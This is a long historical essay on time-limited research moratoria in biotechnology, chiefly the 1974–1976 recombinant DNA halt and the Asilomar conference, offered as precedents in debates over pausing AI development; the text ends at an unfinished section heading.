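# Time-limited moratoria in biotechnology as precedents for a bounded pause in AI development

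## What a time-limited moratorium is and how it differs from a ban

A research moratorium is a temporary stop to a defined kind of work. Since the 1970s, biologists and governments have several times paused a line of research, or tried to, while they worked out how dangerous it was and what rules it needed. In 1974, a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make respiratory viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. Scientists have also repeatedly called for a worldwide halt to heritable human genome editing. Three gene- and cell-therapy organisations asked for a ten-year halt in May 2025, but governments have never agreed on one.

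These episodes now come up in arguments over artificial intelligence, where some people want developers to agree to a time-limited pause. How useful they are as precedents depends on what kind of halt each one was and whether the work was safer afterwards.

### Four kinds of stop

Herzog and Parson (2016) define a modern moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. Their paper, *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compares twelve cases ranging from whaling to cloning and traces the term to Roman edicts that let debtors postpone payment. When a moratorium ends, people may resume the activity freely or under new controls, or the authorities may ban it permanently.

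A **moratorium** is a stop to a defined activity that its proponents present as temporary from the start, whereas a **ban** is a prohibition with no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. The President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, drew the same distinction between indefinite and time-limited prohibition in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002).

Policy on germ line gene therapy, an older name for treatment that changes inherited DNA, shows how a moratorium differs from a ban. Germany made the therapy a crime. In the United States, the committee that reviewed such work for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote only that it would "not at present entertain proposals" for such therapy. Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for the federal commission then studying human cloning, describes what followed when researchers put forward a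 medically defensible proposal aimed at an inherited disease. The American committee could announce a change of policy and review the proposal, whereas the German parliament would have had to amend a statute.

But the American wording named neither a date nor a condition, and by Cook-Deegan's account it had worked as a de facto ban for ten years. In *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, an SRM360 article on proposals to restrict solar geoengineering, Horton writes that a moratorium is a ban in practice if the conditions for lifting it are too demanding or too vague for anyone to meet. He cites germ line gene therapy as his example.

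The label "moratorium" is a poor guide to whether a measure is temporary. Cook-Deegan notes that some people say "moratorium" when they mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Others want a temporary stop but avoid the word. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, in The Hastings Center's *Why Avoid the “M-Word” in Human Genome Editing?*, names four prominent scientists who supported a temporary prohibition on heritable editing but objected to calling it a moratorium. One of them, David Baltimore, explained that people associate the term with very firm rules.

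A **funding pause** is a moratorium in which a funder withholds money but the work stays legal. In 2014 the US government could withhold federal grants, but it could only ask privately funded laboratories to stop. A funder that withdraws also loses oversight of the work. After 1980 the federal government stopped supporting research on in vitro fertilisation, and private centres continued it with clinical fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988, as quoted by Cook-Deegan, that by withdrawing the government had given up its most direct way to influence the field's development.

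A **bounded pause** is a moratorium whose end is fixed in advance by a date, a condition or both. For example, a draft US cloning bill in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council would have imposed a prohibition that expired five years after it took effect. It would also have required the national bioethics commission to report no later than four and a half years after the bill became law, leaving legislators about six months to act on the report.

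A prohibition with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it, so inaction favours the researchers. If the prohibition instead lasts until someone completes a task, inaction favours opponents of the research.

A halt can be both a "funding pause" and a "bounded pause", because the first term describes how it works and the second describes how it ends. The 2014 measure was both, since the government tied its end to the adoption of a new policy.

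### The parts of a halt

Anyone designing a halt must decide which activity stops, who must comply, what enforces the halt, what people do in the meantime, and what ends it.

A moratorium has to specify which activity stops, and cloning shows how hard this can be. Cloning to produce a child and cloning for medical research both begin with the creation of a cloned embryo. A law against that step stops the research too, while a law against starting a pregnancy still lets laboratories create the embryos. A 1998 US Senate bill would have made it a crime to create any human embryo by the usual cloning technique. Drug companies, medical organisations and research groups campaigned against it, and a filibuster blocked it. Narrow laws have the opposite weakness, because researchers develop new techniques that the wording doesn't cover. Herzog and Parson add that a halt meant to reduce danger has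 to allow studies that measure the danger and test ways of controlling it.

A group may bind itself to a moratorium, as biologists did in 1974, or an outside authority may impose one. Some researchers join a voluntary moratorium because they share the concern behind it, and others because they expect outsiders to impose clumsier rules if the profession does nothing. A collective halt also removes an obstacle to individual caution, since a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its competitors.

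A self-imposed moratorium is usually enforced by peer pressure. Funders can also withhold grants, and legislatures can attach penalties. These means can reinforce one another. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* attributes the self-regulation of that period both to scientists' sense of professional obligation and to NIH's ability to stop funding the projects, the vast majority of which it paid for.

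Herzog and Parson's definition of a moratorium does not include what people do during it, although they accept that this may decide whether the moratorium achieves its aim. What people do during a halt matters most for any claim that the halt made research safer. The President's Council on Bioethics argued that a legal moratorium gives researchers a reason they otherwise lack to propose rules before it comes up for renewal.

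A moratorium's end may depend on a date, an outside event, a decision procedure such as a majority vote, or a mixture of these. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a mixture: a fixed period with no clinical use at all, then a voluntary commitment by governments to approve nothing until certain conditions held. The fixed period would last around five years, according to *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019).

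A halt can continue by default if ending it depends on an institution that can disappear, as US policy on fetal research shows. In 1974 Congress suspended federally supported research on living fetuses, except for work meant to save the fetus, until a new national commission had made recommendations. The commission was given four months. After it reported, the government issued regulations in 1975 and the moratorium ended. But the regulations required an ethics board to review riskier projects and all work on in vitro fertilisation, and the board's charter and funding ran out in 1980. Nobody else could approve those projects, so the review requirement in effect prohibited them. Congress imposed a new moratorium in 1985, pending advice from a congressional bioethics committee. That committee lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report, and the moratorium stayed in place until 1993.

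### The three technologies and the harms people feared

**Recombinant DNA** is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Researchers can put it into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies and may make the product that the added genes encode. The technique promised a great deal for biology and medicine. The fear, according to the National Library of Medicine, was that a harmless microbe might acquire antibiotic resistance, the ability to make a toxin, or genes that cause cancer. The bacterium that laboratories used most, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so a worker might unknowingly carry an altered strain out of the building. Many of the people doing this work were biochemists, who tended to regard viruses as chemical reagents and had not trained in microbiologists' precautions.

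**Gain-of-function research** can mean any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but in the policy dispute it means experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) describes the 2014 US pause as covering work that could reasonably be expected to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses in mammals via the respiratory route. Researchers who defend such work want to learn how a dangerous strain might arise in nature so that health authorities can prepare for it. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic, or that someone would use the results to make a weapon.

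**Heritable human genome editing** means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to descendants. Somatic gene editing, which doctors already use to treat disease, changes only the patient's own cells. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives medical and social reasons for a halt. An error could be irreversible and later generations would inherit it, and people might use the technique to select desired traits and eliminate undesired ones. Laws in the United States, across Europe and in much of the rest of the world already prohibit the practice, so the proposed moratorium would add to many national bans. The harm from heritable editing would also spread more slowly than an escaped virus, because an edited child cannot set off an epidemic.

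### Safety gained

People often judge a halt by asking whether the work went well afterwards. That is the wrong comparison, because the work might have gone just as well without the halt. **Safety gained** is how much lower the risk is when work resumes than it would have been had the work never stopped. In symbols, let *R*(halt) be the risk on the day work resumes, and *R*(no halt) the risk that the work would have carried on that same day if nobody had stopped. Then

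safety gained = *R*(no halt) − *R*(halt).

Suppose a type of experiment carries a yearly accident risk of 5 in 1,000 when a halt begins and 1 in 1,000 when it ends. If laboratories would have lowered the risk to 2 in 1,000 over the same period through ordinary experience, the halt reduced it by only 1 in 1,000, not the full 4 in 1,000. This measure leaves out the knowledge and treatments the halt delayed, which people have to weigh separately.

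Nobody can observe *R*(no halt). Three checks give indirect evidence about it:

1. Did people do protective work during the halt that they would otherwise not have done?
2. Was that protective work in force when research resumed?
3. Was the feared risk real?

A moratorium probably adds almost no safety on the day work resumes if no extra protective work was done during the halt, because the halt has only delayed the same risk. It also probably adds almost none if the new rules are still drafts, which protect nobody yet, or if the danger they address does not exist, which leaves no risk to reduce.

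The fetal research moratorium of 1974 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a halt led to extra work. Congress created a commission in the same statute that imposed the halt, and the commission's rules were in force when the halt ended. But the commission might well have written the same rules while research continued. The question about real risk barely applies to this case, because the most committed opponents thought the research wrong in itself. Herzog and Parson call such halts "principled-conflict" moratoria and distinguish them from "risk-management" moratoria, which are meant to buy time to assess and control a danger. The three checks suit the risk-management kind, which in their classification includes both the recombinant DNA and the gain-of-function halts.

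In 1999 twelve European Union member states announced that they would block new authorisations of genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, traceability and labelling. New rules followed in 2001 and 2003 and were in force when approvals resumed in 2004. But several scientific reviews have found the health and environmental risks of these crops similar to those of conventional ones, so the rules can have reduced those risks only slightly. This does not prove that the people who asked for a halt were foolish, since they had to decide before the evidence was available.

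### Why these cases come up in arguments about AI

Under an agreed delay in AI development, competing organisations would stop valuable work for a limited time because of harms of unknown size. There are few historical examples of this. The National Library of Medicine calls the 1974 halt the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that researchers universally observed it, even though many had protested against it. This makes it an obvious case to consider when someone claims that competitors will never hold back together.

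The arguments over pausing AI also resemble those over biotechnology moratoria. Herzog and Parson find that people propose risk-management moratoria when they believe that the possible harm is severe and poorly understood, that existing controls are inadequate, and that continuing makes the problem worse, usually because the activity is growing fast. Advocates of an AI delay hold all three beliefs about advanced AI. Their opponents can point out that, within a few years, experience showed the dangers of recombinant DNA were minimal, and that critics of a cloning moratorium warned it would send American talent overseas.

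People who agree on how much safety a delay would gain may still disagree about whether it is worth having, because they differ over whose interests count. On a **person-affecting view**, a choice should be judged by how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. A delay that holds back medical advances then does serious harm, since some people alive today will die waiting, and the gain in safety must be large enough to outweigh that harm for the same population. On a **longtermist view**, effects on the very many people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in choices made now. Even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction could then justify a long delay, because extinction would prevent all those lives.

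## A voluntary halt: recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–1976

The 1974 halt had a forerunner in a single laboratory. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, because he thought it might carry foreign genes into animal cells. In December 1970 his graduate student Janet Mertz began a project to join SV40 genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another, and grow the product in *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Mertz described this plan to a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might acquire genes from a tumour virus, and he telephoned Berg.

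Berg consulted other colleagues and that autumn postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. The postponement became indefinite when a co-worker moved to another university in 1972, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former NIH director.

Nobody besides Berg had agreed to stop, and the work soon became much easier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed that researchers could cut and join DNA with a single enzyme and multiply the result in bacteria. Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials. He recalls in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) that callers would describe "some kind of horror experiment" without having thought about the danger. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some requests came from people planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg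 had given up two years earlier.

### From a conference vote to a public letter

In June 1973 Boyer described the new method at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a summer meeting of specialists in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Soll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the remaining participants took about half an hour to decide to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973) then told the Academy's president that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a study committee and, if it seemed necessary, guidelines, but did not propose a halt.

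The Academy turned to Berg, who invited six other scientists to a one-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. The idea of a halt came from this meeting. Berg later recalled the geneticist Norton Zinder telling the others that if they had any courage they would ask people not to do the experiments. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wanted an international conference as well, partly, according to Distillations, to limit how long the delay would last.

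Four more scientists signed the committee's letter before publication, including Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the method that the committee was asking people to stop using for certain purposes. The committee released the letter at a press conference on 18 July 1974, thirteen months after the Gordon Conference vote. Laboratories had been free to do any of the experiments during those months.

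### What the letter covered

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** was the construction of new plasmids that might give a strain of bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make a toxin, that the strain did not already have. It also included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combinations already existed in nature.
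- **Type 2** was the joining of DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that copies itself.

The committee was more lenient about experiments that put animal DNA into plasmids or into viruses that infect bacteria. Many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, so the committee wanted researchers to weigh such experiments carefully, but it did not ask them to stop. Other work in the field could continue, so later accounts that describe a moratorium on all recombinant DNA research overstate what the committee requested.

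The committee also asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee experiments that would measure the hazards, develop ways of limiting the spread of recombinant molecules, and write guidelines for researchers. Its last request was for an international meeting early in 1975. The signatories conceded that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that their request would postpone some worthwhile experiments and might end others.

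The signatories set no date for resuming the work. It was to wait until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate methods of preventing the molecules from spreading. Their closing paragraph used a looser test, that people had made "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution" of the open questions. The only clue to the length of the halt was the plan for a meeting early the next year.

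### Why scientists complied

The committee could not enforce its request. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, nevertheless pledged to stop Type 1 experiments he already had under way, although the signatories had asked in their closing appeal only that people not start any. He sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he argued for tightening some of the restrictions. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside work on polio that would have used the new technique.

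The field was small, and its leaders had signed the call for a halt. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, quotes the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky's remark that the list of signatories "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Researchers in the field met at the same conferences and supplied one another with enzymes, viruses and plasmids, so someone who wanted to do a deferred experiment might well have had to ask a signatory for the starting materials.

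Scientists also had little to gain from a secret experiment. Fredrickson points out that a researcher wins credit for a discovery by publishing the evidence and letting others confirm it. Anyone who published one of the deferred experiments would have revealed the breach. The letter had appeared in the leading journals *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so nobody active in the field could plausibly have claimed not to know about it.

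Funders mattered too, but NIH's power to withhold grants was at first only a background threat, because it had no rules on recombinant DNA in July 1974 and issued its first in February 1975, when the halt was ending. Waiting was also a modest burden for most laboratories, because they could continue other recombinant DNA experiments and expected a decision within months.

Fear of the law probably did more to shape how the halt ended than to make people comply with it. Some scientists worried about outside control in 1974, and an article in *Science* warned that research could suffer if the public came to doubt that scientists were responsible. But the same worry led the journal's editor, Philip Abelson, to oppose the debate, because he expected public alarm to bring harmful restrictions on all research. Legal liability became a vivid concern only on the third evening of the 1975 conference,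 when lawyers explained to the participants how a court might treat an accident.

### Whether everyone complied

The National Library of Medicine says that all researchers observed the halt. Grace accepts this claim, and Distillations calls the response an unmatched show of allegiance. None of the histories discussed here reports a breach of the 1974 halt. Yi describes a breach by the San Francisco group that cloned the insulin gene, but it came later in the 1970s and violated the rules that had replaced the halt.

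This evidence is good for academic laboratories, which had to publish, but much weaker for anyone else. Nobody inspected laboratories or asked them to report, and a secret military or industrial project would have left no trace in the journals. In the same years, NIH had begun to share certain hybrid viruses only with outside researchers who signed a memorandum accepting precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of these signers, members of the same scientific community, did not keep to it. Three journals had publicised the halt, whereas the memorandum covered work inside the signers' own laboratories, where colleagues elsewhere could not see it.

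The halt did not stop scientists and universities from preparing to profit from the technique. Stanford filed for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's basic methods in November 1974, during the halt. The filing broke no promise, because the committee had asked people to defer experiments and had not mentioned patents. But Yi finds that the suspension complicated the question of who first invented gene cloning. The patents did not credit Mertz, whose own cloning experiment had stopped in 1971.

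### The conference at Asilomar

The international meeting was held from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 scientists came, including about 60 from twelve countries outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. Baltimore told the participants at the opening that if they could not agree, there was nobody else they could turn to.

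Three working groups had to propose rules and disagreed about how strict to be. The plasmid group, led by Richard Novick, brought a long, cautious report that sorted many classes of experiment by danger. The animal virus group had misunderstood the schedule and wrote its proposal after dinner on the night before the conference. Its members thought existing guidelines for work with cancer viruses were sufficient for most experiments. The only dissenter, NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, wanted researchers to put animal-virus DNA into bacteria only when they had theoretically safe carriers. A day later the group issued a new, unanimous report that endorsed both secure laboratories and weakened organisms.

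Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did most to make weakened organisms part of the solution. He led a session on designing bacteria, plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do no harm. That night a group of specialists in lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, stayed up and drafted a design for a safer version by morning. Such organisms gave the participants a way to resume dangerous work without first proving it harmless.

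The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University described negligence and strict liability and suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists became more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The organising committee worked through the night on a provisional statement.

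The next morning Brenner proposed a test vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority voted in favour. The participants then agreed that some experiments should go ahead and some should not. They argued over details until lunch, when Berg called a vote on the whole statement, which passed with only a handful against.

### Graded containment in place of a yes-or-no halt

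The organisers published the result as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Their main principle was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels:

- *Minimal risk* required ordinary clinical laboratory practice, with laboratory coats and no eating or smoking.
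- *Low risk* added a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, limits on who could enter, and safety cabinets for work likely to produce a mist.
- *Moderate risk* added gloves, air pressure lower than outside so that air flowed inwards, and bacteria and carriers with a reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory.
- *High risk* meant airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened organisms.

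They also kept a short list of experiments that nobody should yet do at any containment level. The table compares the status of the main kinds of experiment before and after the conference.

| Experiment | July 1974 letter | February 1975 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Plasmids that add antibiotic resistance | Defer | Allow, with containment to match the risk; moderate or high when extending the resistance of human pathogens |
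| Cloning of toxin genes | Defer | Defer |
| DNA from animal viruses joined to plasmids | Defer | Allow at moderate risk with weakened organisms; some purified, harmless segments may use existing ones |
| Random fragments of DNA from warm-blooded animals | Weigh carefully | Allow at moderate risk with weakened organisms |
| DNA from cold-blooded animals | Weigh carefully | Allow at low risk with the safest organisms available, unless the product is dangerous |
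| DNA from highly pathogenic organisms | No separate rule | Defer |
| Cultures above 10 litres that could make harmful products | No separate rule | Defer |

The conference was stricter than the 1974 committee about some experiments. The letter allowed researchers, after careful thought, to put random fragments of mouse DNA into an ordinary plasmid. The conference required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened organisms for the same experiment, because the organisers reasoned that DNA from mammals and birds was the most likely to hide viruses that could infect people. They called all these requirements provisional and expected to revise them as knowledge improved.

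### The dissenters

The three best-known opponents of the final statement were Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on bacterial genetics. Watson and Cohen had signed the 1974 letter, but none of the three argued for a longer halt.

On the second day, Watson had called for ending the halt without categorical restrictions like those the plasmid group proposed. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months to make him abandon the movement he had helped start. Watson also complained that nobody could even measure the risks, which was true, but his opponents saw this as a reason for caution. He later described the moratorium as a silly emotional response and called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter that proposed it.

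Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become legislation, and he was partly right. Cohen objected to the procedure at the final vote, because Berg was asking people to approve a statement whose final wording they had not seen. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky have also said that they voted against the statement.

At the conference, Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, circulated an open letter calling for the halt to continue until the public had a say in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

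### When the halt ended

For some experiments, the halt ended with the conference on 27 February 1975, a little over seven months after the committee released its letter. For others, it lasted until NIH issued its Guidelines on 23 June 1976, just over 23 months after the letter.

The earlier date fits most of the deferred work on antibiotic resistance and all the work that laboratories could do safely with organisms they already had. The conference participants had voted that the pause was over. The day after the conference, the new NIH advisory committee, which the signatories of the 1974 letter had asked for, held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. From then on, both the profession and its main funder accepted these experiments.

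The later date fits the experiments that required weakened organisms, which included most work with animal-virus DNA. In the summary statement, the organisers expected such organisms "in the near future", and specialists at a workshop in California in December 1975 were still expecting them soon. For these experiments, the conference had replaced a request to wait with a condition that nobody could yet meet. The Guidelines then officially defined that condition. According to the National Library of Medicine, at the middle of three biological levels NIH required strains so weak that on average one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Researchers still had to obtain a suitable strain, so June 1976 is the earliest that the halt on this work could plausibly have ended.

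Neither date applies to the cloning of toxin genes, because the 1974 committee had asked scientists to defer making plasmids that would cause bacteria to produce toxins, and the conference continued that deferral until better containment became available.

NIH took sixteen months to turn the interim rules into Guidelines. Its committee discussed a first draft at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975 and received many critical letters, most from people who thought the draft was too lax. A new subcommittee rewrote it. In December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. For most experiments the delay did not lengthen the halt, because laboratories could proceed under the interim rules in the meantime.

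It is doubtful that the 1974 committee's conditions had been met by February 1975. The committee had wanted either a better evaluation of the hazards or adequate methods of preventing spread. The organisers admitted in the summary statement that evaluation had proved extremely difficult and that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world. Secure laboratories offered one way to prevent spread, but the weakened organisms that the organisers emphasised most were still in development. Only the looser condition at the end of the letter, some resolution of the outstanding questions, had clearly been met. The halt ended because scientists had agreed on how to work under uncertainty, although they had learned little about the hazards.

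### Who set the agenda

The conference dealt with laboratory accidents and left out human genetic engineering and biological weapons, which Grace reports the organisers excluded deliberately. Krimsky objects that even the discussion of hazards centred on experiments that scientists particularly wanted to do, and ignored commercial ventures and misuse outside universities. Other historians similarly complain that scientists treated a social question as a technical one and kept out people whom the technology might affect.

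Much of the record supports him. Berg drew up the final invitation list from scientists involved in the work. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the participants that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was a social decision. Their technical expertise also had gaps. When the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which members of the plasmid group had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, they admitted that they had probably all had too little experience. Commercial interest was already present too. Stanford applied to patent the technique, and Berg knew of the plans. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

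Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they had more than enough to do with what was already possible. The organisers did warn in the summary statement, though, that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might raise serious problems, and they deferred large cultures that could make harmful products. One working group also warned of military uses and recommended an international treaty against them.

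Berg believes that the scientists' openness about the dangers of their own work won them public trust. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, credit the conference with beginning an exceptional era in the public discussion of science policy. That is a fair claim about what followed, but it does not answer Krimsky's point about who had decided the purpose of the discussion. A broader agenda might also have prevented any agreement in three and a half days, since the participants already had trouble agreeing about plasmids.

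### The Cambridge halt, 1976–1977

The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University had applied early in 1976 for permission to build a containment laboratory. The city council held a hearing on 23 June, the same day that NIH issued its Guidelines. Mayor Al Vellucci, who liked to antagonize the university, suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. Singer came from NIH to testify, as did academics from Harvard and MIT, and the hearing lasted until one in the morning.

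Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium on experimentation and set up a review board of Cambridge residents, including a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist. Unlike the 1974 halt, this one had a stated length from the start, and a public body imposed it.

The board's members visited laboratories, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research. They could not finish in three months, so the council extended the moratorium. It ended in early 1977, after at least twice its stated length, when the council followed the board's recommendations and passed an ordinance that in effect made the NIH Guidelines local law. According to Distillations, Cambridge was the first city to legislate on recombinant DNA. The National Library of Medicine's statement that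 no federal, state or local proposal became law is therefore wrong about Cambridge.

Ann Arbor, San Diego and Princeton debated their own restrictions, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which passed. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Congress was as divided as the rest of the country, with some members favouring strong penalties and others trusting scientists or leaving the matter to local governments.

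Cambridge is the closest thing to a test of Krimsky's complaint, because people with no stake in the experiments examined the scientists' rules and used them as the basis for their own. This suggests that a wider membership at Asilomar would have changed the laboratory precautions only a little. It does not show what such a group would have decided about commercial use or the engineering of human genes, since NIH had written its Guidelines for laboratory research.

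## Safety gained: what the recombinant DNA halt produced

Laboratories resumed the deferred experiments under two kinds of precaution. *Physical containment* uses equipment, air pressure and working habits to keep organisms inside the laboratory. *Biological containment* relies on bacteria and carriers so weak that they should die if they escape. In the Guidelines of June 1976, NIH set out a scale for each kind and matched levels on both scales to types of experiment.

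### Containment levels

The "EK" labels for the levels refer to K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Fredrickson traces the strain to a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure in the whole laboratory than outside it |
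| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that on average one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 organism whose safety researchers have confirmed by feeding it to animals |

NIH assigned a level on both scales to each type of experiment in three broad classes: "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers clone random fragments of an organism's DNA in *E. coli*; the transfer of genes from viruses, plasmids and organelles (cell structures, some of which have their own DNA) into *E. coli*; and work with animal viruses as carriers.

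A laboratory could sometimes make up for a less secure building with better-tested bacteria. For shotgun experiments with primate DNA, for instance, NIH accepted either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. These pairings were informed guesses, because nobody had measured the hazards. They also depended on weakened bacteria that researchers still had to build and NIH had to certify.

### The disabled strain chi-1776

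Roy Curtiss, an Alabama microbiologist, had stopped his own experiments in 1974. At Asilomar he proposed turning the standard laboratory strain into a mutant that would quickly self-destruct if it escaped, and he volunteered to make it, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*. He called the result chi-1776.

Chi-1776 cannot make diaminopimelic acid, which it needs for its cell wall, or thymine, which it needs for its DNA, so it grows only where someone supplies both. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, a review of biological safety systems, credits Curtiss and his colleagues with the first *E. coli* strain built for safety on this principle. *Safety by design* explains that Chi-1776 is also so sensitive to bile that it could not colonise a mammal's gut even without competition from other microbes. The patent on the strain, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, recommends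 deleting genes or disabling the same function twice, so that a chance mutation is unlikely to restore it.

The official standard dates from June 1976, sixteen months after Curtiss volunteered, so NIH cannot have certified chi-1776 against it any earlier. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* dates the strain to 1977. Laboratories eventually gave up chi-1776 for strains that were easier to work with.

By 1979 the microbiologist Stuart Levy had also found that bacteria disabled in this way survived in people at higher levels than their designers had expected. Many years later the Harvard geneticist George Church identified a probable reason, which he described to Grace. Wild *E. coli* make the nutrients that the disabled strains cannot, and release them when they break open. When Church and his colleagues broke open wild bacteria in the presence of disabled ones, the disabled ones survived.

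The doubled mutations in the patent protect against a strain regaining a lost function, but they cannot stop it from feeding on its neighbours. Church had a stake in this finding because his group had developed a rival method of disabling bacteria, but the test is simple enough for other laboratories to check.

NIH's numerical standard has outlasted chi-1776. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* describes a recent safety system with a laboratory escape rate below one in ten billion and presents this as a hundredfold improvement on the NIH limit.

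### Tests of the hazard

In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether recombinant DNA could turn the E. coli strain K-12 into a dangerous germ. They reviewed existing evidence about how the strain behaves in the gut and what makes a bacterium cause disease. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to NIH that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA in the laboratory could not convert K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

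Much of the reasoning was already available in 1975. Fredrickson notes that the plasmid working group at Asilomar had calculated how unlikely such a conversion was, but that the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb this. The British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith also presented experiments there indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. A longer conference, or a workshop for infectious-disease specialists during the halt, might have produced the Falmouth conclusion two years earlier.

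The Falmouth group had addressed epidemics, which left open whether K-12 carrying a harmful gene could hurt the person who swallowed it. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH designed an experiment to find out. They chose polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents and infects mice so easily that even a small leak of active virus ought to show up. Their team put the complete viral DNA into *E. coli*, fed the bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and checked the animals for infection.

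The results appeared in 1979. Living bacteria that carried polyoma DNA did not infect the mice by either route. But injecting mice with a bacterial virus that carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, or with DNA from that virus, did infect them, though far less readily than polyoma virus itself.

Both sides found support in these results. Defenders of the research pointed to the results with living bacteria, since a laboratory worker was most likely to swallow those. Critics, including Rosenberg and Simon in *Nature* that December, argued that the injection results showed a real risk. The defenders had the better case on accidental infection, because workers rarely inject themselves with purified carriers by mistake, and ordinary polyoma virus would pose a greater risk to them if it infected people. The critics were right that cloning had not made the viral genes harmless.

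The Guidelines slowed this kind of research. NIH required the strictest containment for the polyoma work, and about three years passed between its planning and the published results. In the preface to his memoir of the controversy, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

### How NIH relaxed the rules

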